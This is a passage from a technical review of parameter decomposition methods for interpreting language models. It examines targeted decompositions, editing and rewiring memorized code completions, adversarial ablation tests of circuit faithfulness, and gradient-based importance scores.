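This is a lookup table of token positions, much like the contrived decomposition that requiring components to be ablatable in any combination is supposed to rule out. It passes even an adversarial test, because each entry maps the activations at the other four positions to zero. The same construction works for any target set with fewer distinct positions than the matrix has input dimensions (768 for most matrices in this model), provided the activations are linearly independent. The non-target data also have to determine each $w_i$ in the directions outside the span of the five activations.

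Vigouroux and Sharkey found 77 alive subcomponents across the 24 matrices and checked them in two ways. First, they repeated the decomposition from another random starting point. They matched each subcomponent in one run to the subcomponent in the other run whose matrix had the highest cosine similarity to its own, then compared the read vectors and the write vectors separately. As a baseline, they replaced the second run with untrained random values. They report strong agreement, especially between read vectors. Write vectors in the query and key matrices agreed less, perhaps because the two matrices can change together without altering which positions attend to each other.

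They contrast this with the average similarities between runs of the full decomposition, which are 0.48 for write vectors and about 0.51 for read vectors. The comparison is a little unfair to tPD, because the averages for the full decomposition come from matching each vector separately against a larger pool of candidates, which raises the similarity of the best match. However, some agreement between the tPD runs is almost guaranteed, because if only one subcomponent in a matrix is in use at some position, it has to write whatever the original matrix writes there. The agreement between read vectors is better evidence, since the two prompts barely constrain them. But both runs used the Pile as non-target data, so the result shows that the read vectors are reproducible with the Pile, but not that they would be the same with other non-target data.

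In the other check, Vigouroux and Sharkey changed the target data by decomposing the model on each prompt separately, then looked for the 77 joint subcomponents in the results.

| Where the joint subcomponent has a strong match | Number |
|---|---|
| Only in the "numpy" decomposition | 18 |
| Only in the "pandas" decomposition | 19 |
| In both | 32 |
| In neither | 8 |

About 90% of the joint subcomponents therefore also appear when the target data are half as large. This is encouraging, but the two prompts are nearly identical in form. A target set that required the same mechanisms in more varied combinations could split them into different subcomponents.

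### The same components, slices or mergers?

Vigouroux and Sharkey state that the targeted subcomponents differ from those of a full decomposition. One reason is that a targeted subcomponent describes only what a mechanism does on the activations that the target data produce, as in the slice of the identity matrix. Another is that several subcomponents from the full decomposition merge into one. As evidence of merging, they point out that the two Python prompts activate 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition of the same model but only 77 in the targeted one.

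Both numbers refer to the same inputs, so inactive subcomponents can't explain the difference, as they could if we were comparing total alive counts. But some of the 1,708 may have importances too small to matter. The 77 is also limited evidence about the model. Five activation vectors per matrix require at most five subcomponents per matrix, or 120 in total, however many mechanisms the model uses, so a large gap was unavoidable.

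Because of merging, Vigouroux and Sharkey advise choosing target data that separate the mechanisms a researcher wants to tell apart and activate as few other mechanisms as possible.

A targeted subcomponent can also differ from the full-data ones without being a simple sum of them. In a constructed example, a matrix has a single mechanism, $W=ue_1^\top$, so it outputs $u$ whenever feature $e_1$ is present. This feature is common in all kinds of text, but on the target data it always occurs with a second feature $e_2$, which is absent elsewhere and which $W$ maps to zero. The target input is thus $e_1+e_2$, and the non-target input is $e_1$.

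The natural decomposition has the subcomponent $ue_1^\top$ and an empty catch-all component, and the subcomponent is needed on both inputs. An alternative decomposition has the subcomponent $ue_2^\top$ and the catch-all component $\Delta=u(e_1-e_2)^\top$. On the target input, the subcomponent writes $u$ and the catch-all component writes nothing. On the non-target input, the catch-all component writes $u$ and the subcomponent writes nothing. Both outputs are correct under every permitted mask, and the subcomponent is needed only on target data. The importance loss is therefore lower for the alternative, even though its subcomponent reads a feature the original matrix ignores.

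Subtracting $ue_2^\top$ from the weights would stop the matrix from responding on the target data and change nothing elsewhere. This would look like removing a mechanism specific to the target data, although the matrix has only a single, general mechanism. Target data that also contained $e_2$ without $e_1$ would prevent this, because the subcomponent would then output $u$ where the original matrix outputs zero. VPD's frequency loss can also favor splitting $ue_1^\top$ into $ue_2^\top$ and $u(e_1-e_2)^\top$ on the same inputs. In tPD, the incentive comes from the importance loss, which doesn't penalize the catch-all component.

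Nobody has compared the weights of targeted and full-data subcomponents in a language model. The comparison would be fairly easy, since both kinds of decomposition exist for the four-layer model. One could measure each targeted subcomponent's cosine similarity to the closest full-data subcomponent, and to the best weighted sum of the full-data subcomponents used on the same prompts. One could also repeat both measurements with the weighted similarity, which compares what two matrices do to the target activations.

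If a targeted subcomponent is the same as a full-data one, the two should be similar by every measure. If it is a slice of a full-data subcomponent, the two should be similar on target activations but not in their weights as a whole. If it is a merger of several, their sum should match it well when no single one does. Single matches can be compared with the average similarity of 0.283 between two full decompositions that differ only in their starting point. Sums should be compared with sums of equally many full-data subcomponents chosen at random, because adding more terms always improves the fit.

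### A submodel for CSS

To decompose a broader ability, Vigouroux and Sharkey used CSS files from the Pile as target data, removing the comments to avoid picking up mechanisms for plain English. They again used the Pile as non-target data. They found it useful to add a loss that compares the model's output with the output of all the subcomponents together, without the catch-all component. They also applied weight decay to unused subcomponents.

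| | CSS decomposition | Full decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponent slots | 6,584 | 38,912 |
| Alive subcomponents | 1,638 | 9,972 |
| Mean number in use per position | 89.6 | 205 |
| Training steps | 50,000 | 400,000 |

The run took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition, but the narrower data accounts for only part of this saving. Counting both batches, tPD processed about 3.3 billion tokens, a quarter of the 13 billion in the full run. Much of the remaining saving comes from fewer slots and a far smaller causal importance network, with two layers of width 1,024 instead of eight of width 2,048. This comparison doesn't show how well a full decomposition would work with a similarly small network.

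Vigouroux and Sharkey describe the mean divergence of 0.45 under adversarial masking as better than the full decomposition's. Bushnaq and colleagues report 0.83 and 0.93 for the full decomposition, but those are averages over the whole Pile, and CSS may be easier to reconstruct because it is repetitive. A fair comparison would run the same adversarial search on both decompositions using the same CSS files.

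Vigouroux and Sharkey then ran a model containing only the 1,638 subcomponents on code from The Stack, a large collection of source code, and on English from Wikipedia. Its predictions diverged from the original model's by about 0.6 on CSS and by at least 2 on every other language. On unfamiliar text it tended to repeat one token, such as "the" in English and "count" in Python. The error was substantial even on CSS, where it exceeded the 0.45 that an adversary caused on the target data, although no adversary was involved here. One possible reason is that files in The Stack contain comments, which the target data did not.

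Removing the model's ability to process CSS was harder than isolating it, because the model uses many of the 1,638 subcomponents on other text too. Vigouroux and Sharkey shortlisted those that are often active on CSS but rarely on the Pile in general. One helps predict units such as "px" after a number, another helps predict the hyphen after a keyword, and a third is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing any one of the three made predictions worse on CSS and left them unchanged in other languages. The hyphen subcomponent was sometimes active in HTML and Python files, but only where they contained CSS.

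The indentation subcomponent is the most interesting of the three because indentation looks much the same in both languages. Vigouroux and Sharkey conjecture that it encodes some awareness of being in a CSS file. The constructed example suggests that the original matrix might instead treat all indentation alike, and that the fit restricted the subcomponent to CSS because this made it unnecessary on Python. The fit could not have done this with a read direction for CSS in general, because the CSS files contain many positions without indentation, but earlier layers could supply a direction specific to indentation in CSS. Finding a subcomponent for CSS indentation in several runs of the full decomposition as well would favor the conjecture.

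### Erasing and rewiring memorized completions

Vigouroux and Sharkey also applied tPD to a 12-layer transformer with 85 million non-embedding weights, for which no full decomposition exists. Using the same two Python prompts, they found 248 subcomponents. They removed each one separately and measured the effect on both prompts and on more than 100,000 tokens from the Pile, excluding passages that contained either prompt. They measured side effects by the 99th percentile of the divergence across the Pile tokens, which only the worst-affected 1% exceed.

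Some subcomponents mattered only for "numpy", some only for "pandas" and some for both. Several of the shared ones also mattered on ordinary text, including some that are active at the start of every line. When Vigouroux and Sharkey removed the subcomponents specific to one prompt, the model could no longer complete that prompt, while the divergence on other text stayed below 0.01.

For comparison, they fitted an ordinary decomposition on the two prompts alone, without a catch-all component. It reproduced the model's output on the prompts, but removing any of its subcomponents had large side effects on text from the Pile. This is the clearest demonstration that narrow data alone give components unsuitable for editing. Because this comparison leaves out both the non-target data and the catch-all component, it doesn't show how much each contributes.

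In the rewiring experiment, Vigouroux and Sharkey exchanged the write directions of subcomponents in layer 9. They tried only two pairs, one in the value matrix of the attention heads and one in the matrix that leads out of the neurons. Suppose the "numpy" subcomponent has an activation $v_1^\top x=a$ on its prompt and the "pandas" subcomponent has $v_2^\top x=b$ on its own. Replacing $u_1$ with $(b/a)\,u_2$ makes the "numpy" prompt produce what the "pandas" prompt used to produce, and replacing $u_2$ with $(a/b)\,u_1$ makes the "pandas" prompt produce what the "numpy" prompt used to produce.

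The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in natural code. On most tokens from the Pile, its divergence from the original model was below 0.1. This held even where the original model predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons, so the edit did not swap the two tokens everywhere.

Vigouroux and Sharkey regard rewiring as a stricter test than ablation. It shows that the read directions pick out the two prompts precisely and that the write directions control the completions, but it can't show that the original matrices contain separate mechanisms for the two prompts. In the constructed example, $ue_2^\top$ would pass the same test, because exchanging its write direction would change the output only on the target data. Vigouroux and Sharkey also call the task relatively easy because the completions are short memorized sequences, and they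 expect knowledge about the world to be harder to edit.

### How much depends on the non-target data

All the language-model experiments used the Pile as non-target data, and no experiment varied this choice. The choice probably matters, because the non-target data determine which read directions cause no side effects, and their mix determines which side effects are worth avoiding. As with the German subcomponent of the Pile decomposition, the fit does nothing to preserve the model's ability in a language that the data leave out. Without French text in the non-target data, removing a "pandas" subcomponent could damage the model's French.

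The measurements of side effects on the Pile would not reveal such damage, because they test the edits on the same kind of text that shaped the subcomponents. A better test would leave one kind of text, such as French or legal documents, out of the non-target data and then measure side effects on it. Repeating the decomposition with and without that text would also show how much the vectors change, which could be compared with how much they differ between two starting points.

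A targeted decomposition therefore still depends on a broad distribution of inputs. It needs many fewer subcomponents than a full decomposition, but the researcher has to decide what counts as the model's ordinary input, which could be difficult if the model's training data are not public.

### Backup mechanisms hidden in the catch-all component

If a model has two mechanisms that can each do the same job, the importance loss favors keeping one and marking the other as unnecessary. Full decompositions also have this problem, but the other mechanism may still get its own subcomponent if some other input requires it. In tPD, that mechanism becomes part of the catch-all component.

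Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for such cases by removing a subcomponent from the full model and, separately, from a reduced model that keeps only the active subcomponents. If the catch-all component or an inactive subcomponent contains a backup, the removal should do much less damage in the full model than in the reduced one. They flagged a subcomponent when its removal raised the divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model and by more than 0.2 in the reduced one.

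To check the test, they trained a small network to copy a number and randomly switched off one of its two attention layers during training, so that each layer learned to do the job alone. The decomposition missed many of the redundant subcomponents, and the test detected this. The test found no sign of missing mechanisms in the 12-layer Python experiment, but it found preliminary evidence of some in the CSS decomposition. More could be missing, since the test applies to only a small fraction of subcomponents. A researcher who wants to remove a fact completely therefore can't assume that a targeted decomposition has found every copy.

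### Two sentences in GPT-2-small

In November 2025, before tPD existed, Christensen and Smith used SPD to decompose GPT-2-small, a 12-layer language model, on only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They did not use a non-target stream.

Christensen and Smith ran into a problem they call cheating. On such narrow data, most of the model's weights are unused, so the decomposition can write new computations into them instead of finding the original ones. It often kept more subcomponents than necessary active in the last layer, which let it leave the other layers nearly empty. For "golf", for example, a few subcomponents in the last layer could raise the probability of the right token. Christensen and Smith countered this by replacing only a random selection of the decomposed layers at a time and leaving the rest of the model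 intact. A shortcut in one layer then can't depend on the other layers being nearly empty. They expect less cheating with larger datasets, because a shortcut for one sentence would cause errors on others.

Christensen and Smith found 96 active subcomponents in total. The ones they associate with the two facts are in the neurons of layer 0. Two are active only on the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one only on "Woods". Bushnaq and colleagues say this work decomposed a single layer, but the random selection of layers and the results for attention matrices imply that it covered several.

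Christensen and Smith tested the subcomponents by editing the original weights. For a subcomponent with normalized write and read directions $\hat u$ and $\hat v$, they replaced $W$ with $W-(\hat u^\top W\hat v)\,\hat u\hat v^\top$, which removes the part of $W$ that maps $\hat v$ to $\hat u$. This lowered the probability of the correct sport. For Kobe Bryant, the effect was largest when they suppressed one direction for the first name and another for the last name. The edited model could still go from sport to athlete, answering "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. On a set of 100 factual sentences generated by GPT-5, the effects were largely confined to the intended sentence.

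This seems to conflict with the heavy side effects that Vigouroux and Sharkey found when they fitted a decomposition on target data alone. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Christensen and Smith tested three selected subcomponents on short factual sentences, while Vigouroux and Sharkey tested every subcomponent on a large sample of text and looked at the worst-affected tokens. Christensen and Smith also used weight decay, which at their settings, acting alone, would shrink a weight to about 37% of its initial value over the 20,000 steps. This could have removed part of the arbitrary content from the read directions, though the requirement that the subcomponents sum to the original weights works against it.

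The evidence that the facts are stored in layer 0 is also limited. Christensen and Smith warn that editing a layer can change a fact that the layer does not store. They showed this by removing an entire layer where an edit would have worked, and the model still recalled the fact. They could not run this test on layer 0, because removing it breaks the model.

They did not measure how well the decomposition holds up under adversarial masking, check whether another starting point gives the same subcomponents, or test the edits on a broad sample of ordinary text. They also point out that the figure of 96 should be interpreted with care, because an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents keeps working, but attends equally to all the positions it can see. They therefore do not compare their count with those of pruning methods.

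### Fitting VPD on part of the data

A few months before tPD, Bushnaq and colleagues suggested applying VPD to part of the data to recover only the subcomponents relevant to that part. They expected this to take much less compute and be more practical for narrow investigations and edits, but acknowledged that it would not find all of the model's subcomponents.

That limitation is acceptable for many purposes, since someone studying how a model writes CSS rarely needs to know how it handles French. But the results from tPD suggest that the subcomponents found on a subset can also differ from those of a full decomposition. They may be slices or mergers, or they may read directions specific to the chosen data. Decompositions on separate subsets therefore might not add up to a full decomposition. One could test this by decomposing the four-layer model separately on CSS, Python and English, pooling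 the subcomponents, and checking whether the pooled set still reproduces the model when an adversary ablates those that are unnecessary on each input.

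## Fixed components with importance re-estimated for one prompt

Subcomponents found on a narrow set of inputs can differ from those of a full decomposition. A researcher studying one narrow behavior can avoid this by keeping the full decomposition's read and write vectors fixed and re-estimating only how important each subcomponent is. Bushnaq and colleagues did this with the Pile decomposition of their four-layer model, for one predicted token in one short prompt at a time.

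### Fitting importances to a single prediction

The procedure first runs the causal importance network on the prompt. Subcomponents with nonzero importance at a position remain candidates there, and the rest have their importance fixed at zero. On the Pile, the model uses an average of 205 subcomponents per position, so a prediction based on three tokens would start with around 600 candidates.

The fit then treats the candidates' importances as free numbers, with the network's predictions as starting values. Let $p_r(y)$ be the probability that the masked model gives to the chosen token $y$ at the chosen position. Leaving out a constant factor in the last term, the loss is

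$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_r\big[-\log p_r(y)\big]+\tfrac12\max_r\big[-\log p_r(y)\big]+\lambda\sum_{t,c}g_{t,c}^{\,p}.$$

The first term uses random masks, the second uses adversarial masks, and the third pushes towards fewer subcomponents.

This re-estimation differs from the original fit in two ways. It uses one prompt instead of the Pile, and it preserves the probability of one token at one position instead of the probabilities of all tokens at every position. Either change could reduce the number of important subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a version that preserves the whole distribution at the chosen position. Running both versions on the same prompt would show how much of the reduction comes from preserving only one token's probability, but their case studies use only the single-token version.

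The adversary normally shares its masks across many inputs, which keeps it from exploiting noise in idle circuits. This isn't possible with one prompt, so Bushnaq and colleagues let the adversary control only the candidates and give the other subcomponents random masks. The result therefore depends on the importance network. If the network wrongly gives a subcomponent zero importance on the prompt, the fit can't restore it, and the adversary can't reveal the mistake by removing it.

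### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The fit described above keeps 150 subcomponents.

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues refitted the importances using the importances themselves as masks, instead of random or adversarial masks. This task is much easier because each candidate can take any strength between 0 and 1, and only one combination has to work. This fit kept six subcomponents.

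| Probability of "her" | 150 subcomponents | 6 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Importances as masks | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random masks | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial masks | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents form two pathways. Four carry the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost", through the neurons of layer 0 and the attention heads of layer 3. The other two, in the neurons of layer 2, respond to "lost" as a verb and make a pronoun more likely. The six are almost exactly the strongest contributors in the larger set. Removing one of them, in the layer 3 output matrix, from the complete model changes its top prediction to "his". The small set therefore includes important parts of the computation.

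According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six subcomponents fail to suppress pathways that would predict other words. When the adversary restores some of the removed subcomponents, the prediction of "her" almost disappears. Fitting with random masks and no adversary doesn't solve the problem either. That fit kept 14 subcomponents, and the probability of "her" still fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks.

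The comparison between 150 and six somewhat exaggerates the effect of the masks, because the second fit also used a higher importance coefficient (1.0 instead of 0.09), which alone would favor a smaller set.

Fixed subcomponents still leave a lot of room for misleading solutions, because there are about 63 trillion ways to choose six subcomponents from 600, even before adjusting their strengths.

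Two similar prompts show that the small set is fragile even without adversarially chosen masks. When "lady" replaces "princess", the same six subcomponents still give "her" a probability of 0.895 if everything else is absent, but only 0.275 under random masks.

The other prompt is "The prince lost his crown", where the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. Fitting with the adversary keeps 160 subcomponents, 95 of which are also among the princess prompt's 150 at the same positions. Fitting without it again keeps six, none of which are among the princess prompt's six. Both prompts have "lost" in the same position, but one small set represents it with a pair of subcomponents in layer 2 and the other with a pair in layer 0. The larger princess set contains both pairs as parts of the same pathway. The small fits seem to select different parts of a shared mechanism, so comparing only the small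 sets would greatly exaggerate how differently the model handles the two prompts.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term *circuit non-uniqueness* for cases where two different parts of a model can each preserve its performance on the same task. When this happens, showing that a set of components is sufficient for the task doesn't show that it is the mechanism the model uses.

### Why beating the model is a warning sign

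Keeping only six subcomponents raises the odds of "her" from 1.4:1 in the complete model to 8.5:1, so the net effect of the other subcomponents is to make "her" less likely. The aim is to explain the complete model, which gives other words a combined probability of 0.414, and an explanation that omits those subcomponents describes a different computation.

The loss favors this because its reconstruction term, $-\log p(y)$, falls from 0.53 for the original model to 0.11 at a probability of 0.895, and reaches zero at a probability of 1. The fit can therefore lower this term by removing subcomponents that support other words. A loss that preserved the whole distribution would penalize the change, since a shift from 0.586 to 0.895 implies a divergence of at least 0.32.

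By this standard the 150 subcomponents also look suspicious. They give "her" a probability of 1.000 when everything else is absent, which implies a divergence of at least 2.4, much worse than for the six. The warning sign therefore doesn't distinguish the two sets, and the case for the larger one depends on its score under adversarial masks.

That score is harder to inflate because the adversary can always leave every candidate fully present, which nearly restores the original model and its probability of 0.586. A competent adversary should therefore keep any set's score from rising much above 0.586, so 0.443 is fairly close to the best possible result. But the loss is still one-sided, because a subcomponent that lowers the probability of "her" can count as unneeded as long as the probability stays high enough when it is present. The 150 subcomponents may explain why "her" is likely but not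 why its probability is 0.586 instead of 0.9.

The count of 150 may also be wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues think all 150 probably play some role, since the fit would otherwise have dropped them. But an adversary that works on a single prompt might exploit noise among the candidates and make some of them look necessary when they aren't. On the other hand, the drop from 0.586 to 0.443 suggests that something is still missing.

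The post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* found similar problems in a different kind of model, one where most weights are exactly zero. It tested a method by Gao and colleagues that searches for the few units needed to perform a task. The method found about 30 units that could perform a nonsense task with over 95% accuracy. The task was to predict "is" after sentences with a male name and "when" after sentences with a female name. The corresponding task with ordinary pronouns needed about ten units.

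In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the gender of the first of two names. The training prompts always paired a male name with a female name, so choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name worked equally well. Many of the extracted circuits used this second rule and failed when both names had the same gender, although the original model usually got those prompts right.

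The post suggests one way small circuits can score too well. Removing many units shrinks the final activations, and a normalization step then scales them up again, which amplifies the few remaining contributions. When the author kept the scaling at its original values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. The Pile model also normalizes its activations, so the same effect may contribute to the 0.895. In a comment on the post, a researcher working on parameter decomposition reports similar problems with its graphs and adds that when one can remove many units, one can choose units whose effects cancel to give the desired answer. The commenter recommends letting an adversary choose which of the unneeded units to remove.

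Bushnaq and colleagues conclude in their forum announcement that their results cast some doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, which usually have no adversary. A few prompts in one small model are limited evidence for such a broad claim, but *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) provides more. It compares circuits of equal size and finds that standard faithfulness scores can favor the worse one. In one setting, the favored circuit in these misranked pairs performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse on held-out data.

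### Closing a bracket

The second case study uses the prompt `< u , v >`. After "v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Fitting with the adversary keeps 158 subcomponents, and fitting with importances as masks keeps 14. The importance coefficients are closer this time, at 0.05 and 0.1, so they are less likely to explain the difference in counts. The set of 14 predicts the bracket correctly when everything else is absent but fails completely under adversarial masks.

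Removing one of two later-layer subcomponents from the complete model lowers the bracket's probability to 0.158 or 0.243, depending on which is removed, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. Probability then shifts to other closing symbols such as ")", which suggests that the model still predicts a closing symbol but no longer identifies the correct one.

The attention heads of layer 1 test the masks more directly. Removing five of their output subcomponents at "v" from the complete model lowers the bracket's probability to 0.015. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the same five from the set of 158, the probability fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks but stayed at about 1.000 with importances as masks. A researcher using the importances as masks would therefore wrongly conclude that the layer 1 output doesn't matter here.

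The close match between 0.015 and 0.021 may be partly accidental, because the adversary lowers the probability anyway. The error with importances as masks is stronger evidence, because it comes from an ordinary ablation that a researcher might well perform, not from an unreasonably strong adversary.

### Ruling out a lookup table

Whole decompositions can mislead in the same way as small sets of components for a single prompt. The extreme case is Bushnaq and colleagues' counterexample, a contrived lookup table with one invented component for each training input.

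For example, the network $y=2x$ has a single weight. If it has 1,000 different nonzero training inputs, the lookup table has 1,000 components, each equal to 2 and each declared necessary on only one input. A leftover component of $2-2000=-1998$ brings the total to the network's weight of 2.

On the seventh input, only the seventh component is supposedly needed. The weight is 2, and the output correct, whether one removes all the other components or none of them. The weight is wrong only when some of the unneeded components are removed and others are kept. With just the seventh and eighth components it is 4, and with everything except the leftover it is 2,000. Requiring the output to stay the same under any combination of removals therefore rules out the table.

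The other losses are no lower for the natural decomposition, which has a single component equal to 2 that the network uses on every input. Both decompositions use one component per input, so their importance losses are equal. The frequency loss is lower for the table. If each input appears once in a batch of 1,000, the loss is 1,000 for the table and $1000\log_2 1001\approx9{,}967$ for the natural decomposition, omitting the common factor.

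The requirement works here because every component responds to every input. A table whose components did not respond to each other's inputs would meet the requirement. The table constructed earlier for the two Python prompts is an example, and the same construction works for a single short prompt. This is a good reason to keep the Pile subcomponents fixed when studying one prompt.

### Combining explanations of different inputs

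The same requirement is what should allow researchers to combine explanations of single inputs. Suppose the components in $S_1$ explain the output on $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ explain the output on $x_2$. On $x_1$, any component that is only in $S_2$ is unneeded, so adding it should change nothing. The same holds on $x_2$ for components that are only in $S_1$. This gives

$$f(x_1\mid S_1)\approx f(x_1\mid S_1\cup S_2),\qquad f(x_2\mid S_2)\approx f(x_2\mid S_1\cup S_2).$$

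The lookup table fails here, because combining the explanations of two inputs gives a weight of 4, which is wrong for both.

The argument also applies to positions within a text. A component needed at only one word can be present at all of them, so one fixed set of weights can replace a different set at each position. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to start by explaining individual inputs, combine those explanations to cover narrow behaviors such as closing brackets, and gradually work towards explaining the whole model.

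The princess and prince prompts offer a simple test. Their larger sets contain 150 and 160 subcomponents and share 95, so the combined set has 215. With only those present, the model should still predict "her" for the princess and "his" for the prince. This is less certain for the small sets. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only the prince's six subcomponents, the model predicted "his". It is an open question whether the model would predict "her" with all 12 present.

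Even for the larger sets, the argument is weaker than for ideal importances, because each set preserves the probability of only one token. Also, some subcomponents may be candidates on only one of the two prompts. On the other prompt, the fit tested them only with random masks, but combining the sets switches them all fully on.

### How much robustness is enough

For the whole model, the argument depends on how well the decomposition withstands ablation. A long adversarial search on Pile text can find ablations that make the model's predictions worse than uniform guessing, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents matter a great deal. Combining explanations could produce such a combination, especially as the combined set grows and contains more subcomponents that are unneeded on any given input.

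Full robustness is also the wrong target, because a decomposition could fail against an unrestricted adversary and still be good enough for combining explanations. In the earlier example of 10,000 idle circuits that each add $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, an unrestricted adversary could produce noise of about $5{,}000\,\varepsilon$ by selecting only circuits with the same sign. Combining explanations might also leave thousands of idle circuits on, but because other inputs need them, not because of their signs on the current input. If 2,500 stayed on, the noise would typically be around $50\,\varepsilon$.

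Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that idle circuits are somewhat involved in the output, so leaving them out makes an explanation slightly inaccurate. They consider this worthwhile because the explanation becomes much shorter and still predicts the model's behavior in almost every case of interest.

The test can also be too strict because it treats each rank-one subcomponent separately. If two subcomponents belong to one mechanism, the adversary can remove one and keep the other, even though the researcher would only remove the whole mechanism. It is unclear how much this matters in practice.

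Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a practical standard of robustness to the ablations and data one will actually use. This standard allows for some failures, since the damage from an ablation that hits a weak point may be tolerable if it affects only a few inputs.

This standard depends on the purpose. Someone editing a model should test one fixed ablation on varied text, while someone combining explanations should test the combined sets on each of the inputs they are meant to explain. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the adversary could concentrate on sums of the subcomponents that are important on other inputs in the same batch, which would help with combining explanations. The batches would still come from the chosen data, so passing this test on the Pile wouldn't guarantee that explanations of very different text can be combined.

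## Importance measured by gradients or activation features

Scoring importance by ablation requires choosing masks as well as inputs, and the results can depend heavily on both. Some decomposition methods instead score components by gradients or by features of the network's activations, which requires inputs but no masks. Judging by their formulas, the choice of inputs seems to matter at least as much for these methods as for ablation.

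### Gradients in APD

APD, the first method in the series, estimates the effect of removing a component instead of measuring it. The estimate uses the gradient of the output, which records how fast each output number changes as one adjusts each weight. Braun and colleagues define the attribution of component $P_c$ on input $x$ as

$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i\frac{\partial f_o(x,\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2},$$

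where $i$ runs over all the weights $\theta$ and $o$ over the $d$ outputs. If the output were a linear function of the weights, the inner sum would be exactly the amount by which removing $P_c$ changes output $o$.

The hand-worked network $y=Wx$ is linear in its weights, so the estimate is exact and the attribution is $\lVert P_cx\rVert/\sqrt2$. This is zero exactly when $P_cx=0$, the same condition as under ablation. Gradients therefore also favor the axis pair on axis inputs and the diagonal pair on diagonal inputs.

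On distribution C, which contains only $e_1$, the attribution of $P_t$ is the same for every $t$, so the attributions don't determine its read direction either. APD still chooses $t=0$, because it penalizes the singular values of the components it selects, and the only nonzero singular value of $P_t$, $\sqrt{1+t^2}$, is smallest there. This fits Braun and colleagues' remark that learned components "ignore directions along which there are no activations". But the choice comes from a preference for small weights, and it is right only if the network's other inputs happen to lie along $e_2$.

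### Selecting components across a batch

APD computes each component's attribution on each input separately. It then selects components with batch top-k, which ranks the attributions for all inputs in a batch together and keeps a fixed number of them. Whether a component is selected on one input therefore depends on the other inputs in the batch.

Suppose a batch has three inputs and APD keeps three components in total. The largest attributions are 0.9 on the first input, 0.8 and 0.7 on the second, and 0.6 on the third. APD keeps the components with the three largest attributions, which leaves the third input with none. If the second input had needed only one component, the third would have kept its own. The ranking also favors inputs with large values, since for $y=Wx$, doubling $x$ doubles all its attributions.

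The fixed number can also be too high for a batch. In APD's residual-network experiments, some batches contained fewer active features than the number of components APD had to keep, so it spread the computation for single features across several components. Selecting the top $k$ on each input separately would stop inputs from competing, but every input would then get the same number of components, however many features it contained. Braun and colleagues also devised a version that needs no fixed number because it penalizes $\sum_c|A_c(x)|^p$, but it worked less well in early trials for reasons they don't know.

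### Where gradients mislead

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the weights, but removing a component can be a large change. Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two positions, and one component supplies the whole difference of 10 between their scores. The higher-scoring position then gets an attention weight of 0.99995. Removing the component lowers this to 0.5, but the gradient-based estimate of the drop is only 0.00045. The estimate is too small because the head is saturated, so small changes in the scores barely change the attention weight.

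Gradients can also miss a component that keeps a neuron off. If one component adds 1 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 3, the ReLU returns zero. Removing the second component raises the neuron's output to 1, but that component's attribution through the neuron is zero because the gradient of an inactive ReLU is zero. In the ping pong network, the destination depends on this kind of suppression.

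Both errors occur only on inputs that saturate the head or switch the neuron off, so the accuracy of the attributions also depends on the data.

Braun and colleagues knew their attributions were imperfect. In some experiments they also trained APD to match the network's hidden activations, because the components might otherwise produce the right outputs by a different computation. They suggested replacing the attributions with either integrated gradients, which average the gradient over many intermediate steps, or a learned mask for each component on each input.

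SPD's learned importances resemble the second suggestion. When Bushnaq and colleagues introduced SPD, they wrote that attribution methods often approximate causal importance poorly and sometimes fail basic sanity checks. They also wanted to avoid APD's high memory use and its sensitivity to settings.

### Decomposing the gradients themselves

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, April 2025) proposes L3D, a method that decomposes gradients instead of weights. L3D builds on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many different weight settings give the same behavior. Large networks have many directions in weight space that don't change the loss on the training data. Chrisman and colleagues add the premise that even more directions probably have no effect on the loss for a subset of that data.

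The 2×2 identity network has four weights. If the data contains only $e_1$, only the first column of the matrix affects the output, so the two weights in the second column can change freely. Adding $e_2$ to the data removes both free directions. More generally, a weight change that preserves the outputs on a whole dataset also preserves them on any part of it, so narrowing the data can't reduce the number of free directions. Finding out how many it adds in a real network requires measurement.

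These free directions are what make a sparse explanation of one input possible, but they are also the ones that narrow data leave arbitrary.

L3D compares the output on each input $x$ with a *reference output* $y_r$, using a measure $D$ of the difference between them. It then takes the gradient of $D$ with respect to the weights,

$$G=\nabla_W D\big(f(x,W),\,y_r\big),$$

and learns two matrices that compress and rebuild it. The first, $V^{\text{in}}$, turns the gradient into one number per direction. L3D keeps only the largest of these numbers, again ranking them across the batch, and $V^{\text{out}}$ turns them back into a gradient. Writing $\Lambda$ for the selection step, the loss is

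$$L=\frac{\lVert G-V^{\text{out}}\Lambda V^{\text{in}}G\rVert}{\lVert G\rVert}.$$

The method produces the columns of $V^{\text{out}}$, which Chrisman and colleagues call subnetworks. Each has length 1 and an arbitrary sign. They are not parameter components in the usual sense, because the method does not require them to sum to the network's weights.

### The choice of reference

Chrisman and colleagues considered three kinds of reference output: a uniform vector, the average output, and the output on another randomly chosen input. They chose the third because a uniform vector ignores the data and an average may not resemble any real output. All three seemed to work in early trials, but the researchers did not compare them rigorously.

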